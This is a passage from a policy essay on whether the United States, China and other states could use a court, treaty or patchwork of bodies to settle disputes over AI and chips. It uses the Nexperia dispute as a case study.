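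One of the omitted courts serves the Andean Community of Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru. Helfer and Karen Alter later found that it was among the world's busiest international courts, but that nearly all of its rulings concerned patents, trademarks and other intellectual property, and that it had much less influence outside that field. This supports Helfer and Slaughter and suggests that an independent AI court should start with a narrow subject.

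Posner and Yoo's theory implies that the United States and China might let arbitrators decide a single question, such as whether inspectors followed the agreed procedure at a data centre, but would avoid or defy a standing court. Helfer and Slaughter's theory implies that a standing court could work if governments kept some control over it. It would help most when a state needed others to believe a long-term promise, such as one to keep supplying chips.

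Neither side's evidence is very relevant to a dispute between two rivals over technology that both consider vital to their armed forces. The European and Andean courts served neighbours with common markets, and national judges or agencies applied many of their rulings. Since 2005, the United States has emptied the World Trade Organization's appeals bench, roughly as Posner and Yoo would have expected. But most members still wanted independent judges, and some created a substitute. Posner and Yoo's argument therefore probably applies better to the United States and China, while Helfer and Slaughter's probably applies better to a coalition of smaller states.

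### The case against a new body

The leading powers prefer to bargain with each other. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. But his government does negotiate directly with China on AI. According to the White House, the two presidents agreed in September to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

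China founded WAICO and says it wants broad international cooperation, but it too takes up its disputes with the United States directly. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reported that Beijing justified the extension by citing a consensus between the two heads of state. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that Xi spoke at the Shenzhen summit of the need to "manage differences". So far, neither government has offered to let an outsider judge those differences.

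Direct talks also let the two governments trade concessions on unrelated issues. Their autumn 2025 deal covered rare earths, chip companies and fentanyl ingredients, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), and soybeans, according to the BBC's *China to ease chip export ban in new trade deal*. An AI body could not offer Washington soybean sales in return for a chip licence.

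A new body would also give states another opportunity for forum shopping, taking a dispute to whichever institution is most likely to favour them. During the 1990s Chile barred European boats that caught swordfish in the south-east Pacific from landing their catch in its ports. In 2000 the European Union complained to the World Trade Organization about access to the ports, while Chile brought a case about conserving the fish to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The two institutions could have issued conflicting rulings on largely the same dispute, but the parties suspended both cases in 2001 and made a temporary deal.

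The United States and China could do the same with AI. Washington might take its complaint about distillation to a body of its allies, while Beijing might ask WAICO's members to condemn the chip controls. Each would then have a favourable finding to quote, which could make a settlement harder. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that such contests are particularly common between strategic adversaries and can damage wider cooperation.

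Treaties are also slow. Governments began detailed work on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1980 and finished it in 1992, and it took effect in 1997. AI would change a great deal in that time. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. They acknowledge that better methods will keep making models of any given size more capable. A limit that looked safe when governments signed might therefore be too loose by the time they ratified.

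### How governments handled Nexperia without a mediator

The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, is a good test of how much governments can resolve on their own. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion.

On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, took the power to block Nexperia's decisions, using a law that no minister had invoked since 1952. According to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he was worried that the chief executive had improperly transferred money, technology and other assets to a foreign entity. In October an Amsterdam court separately suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under a trustee.

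China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The standoff threatened to stop car production in several countries, as TechRepublic's *Netherlands Pauses Move to Seize Chinese-Owned Chipmaker Nexperia* (2025) reported.

Trump and Xi did much to break the deadlock when they met in South Korea at the end of October, because their deal included a Chinese promise to let chip shipments resume. The Dutch were not part of that deal. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) says China and the United States had "informed" the Netherlands about it. Dutch and Chinese officials then held talks in Beijing, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. *Nation seeks follow-up actions on Nexperia* (Wang and Zhong, 2025) reports that China still assigned the Dutch "sole responsibility" for the disruption.

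The governments calmed the Nexperia crisis in seven weeks, far faster than a trade panel could have. But they did not settle who would control the company, and its Dutch and Chinese sides have since grown more separate. The Dutch side stopped sending wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, to the Chinese plants, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). Nexperia's managers complain that the Chinese side has built a rival supply chain.

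In July 2026 the two governments agreed to create good conditions for the companies to settle the matter through consultation, China's commerce ministry said, as Wang (2026), in *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*, reported. The companies mostly went to court instead:

- In May, Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in the Chinese city of Dongguan for 8 billion yuan and the return of its control. The court later froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets.
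- By early November, Nexperia had begun a $2 billion claim against Wingtech in Amsterdam, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).
- On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reported that the order also forbids Wingtech to enforce a new Chinese ruling.

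Wingtech says the Dutch order has no effect in China, and that anyone who helps violate the Chinese court's orders could be liable there (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). A manager with duties in both countries may be unable to obey both courts.

Nexperia and Wingtech have both lost heavily. Nexperia took a one-off charge in 2025 worth more than half of its annual revenue, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech's revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, thinks the company's two halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). But officials appointed by the Amsterdam court are asking investors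 about buying a stake, as Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reported.

A mediator could have proposed a wider exchange, in which the Dutch side resumed wafer deliveries, the Chinese plants followed common accounts, and both companies paused their lawsuits while outside accountants examined the alleged transfers. The mediator could not have overruled either court, and the Dutch government insists that its judges must stay free of political interference. Wingtech could still bring a claim under an investment treaty, but the arbitrators would mainly decide on compensation, probably years from now.

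The Nexperia case may even make direct bargaining look more effective than it would be in a dispute over advanced AI chips. Nexperia's chips are old and cheap, and every government involved wanted deliveries to resume, whereas the US government wants to stop deliveries of advanced AI chips to China.

### What direct deals leave out

A dispute can harm third countries that have no say in how it ends. Honda stopped production at a car plant in Mexico during the Nexperia shortage, though Mexico had no part in the dispute. The November rule on remote access to chips puts data centres in Malaysia in a similar position. A body with open hearings would at least let such countries show how a proposed settlement would harm them.

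Direct deals can also lapse quickly. The trade truce was due to end on 10 November 2026, and the two governments extended it by only two months. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reported that Washington also extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which covers subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, until 10 January 2027. Wingtech is on the blacklist, so without an exemption Nexperia could lose American supplies if the suspension ends. The Dutch can lobby both capitals but have no vote on the extension.

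Treaties can fail too, but members normally have to give notice before they leave. A treaty can also adapt to new technology if it leaves the details to later decisions. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can vote by special majority to speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind all members without another round of ratification. An AI treaty could let members change a training limit the same way. The leading powers would probably demand a veto over such changes, which would bring back some of the delay.

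A body also does not have to wait for the United States and China. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in about a year, without either country, and more than 160 states joined. Many states outside the treaty also cut back their use of mines. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave in 2025 because they feared Russia, which had never joined. An AI treaty that limited its members' military power could lose members in the same way if a dangerous neighbour stayed outside. States would give up much less by joining a body that only investigated attacks.

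### A club, an open organisation or a patchwork

| Starting point | Main advantage | Main weakness | A dispute it could take early |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small club of leading states | It controls most of the advanced chips and models | Each leader will want to block cases against itself | One leader's doubts about the other's training runs, if both allow inspections |
| An open organisation of many states | Poorer countries get a vote and a share of the benefits | It has little to offer or withhold if the United States stays out | Two members' quarrel over a shared data centre |
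| A patchwork of existing bodies | It can start soon, with different members for different tasks | Cases can fall into gaps or go to rival forums | An attack on a state that invites investigators |

A club that included both the United States and China would be the most powerful of these, but the hardest to agree on. A club of the United States and its allies would be easier to form and could share chips and models among its members, but China would see it as a party to the dispute. WAICO, an open organisation, has attracted many countries that want chips and models, but its largest potential supplier of advanced chips is not a member.

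The Carnegie Endowment expects AI to be governed by a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. It argues that some tasks need nearly every country and others only a few capable ones, and that voluntary rules can come before treaties. It cites cyberspace as a warning, because quarrels between the major powers left the rules there badly fragmented.

A patchwork of bodies is the most realistic place to start, since it does not require the United States and China to agree on a new institution. Its members could reduce forum shopping with a rule against taking the same dispute to more than one body. That rule would bind only states that accepted it, so agreed standards for evidence may matter more. If the Paris Call's signatories and some of WAICO's members used the same investigators and preserved logs in the same way, a government could still choose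 a friendlier forum, but it would find it harder to get a more favorable account of the facts there.
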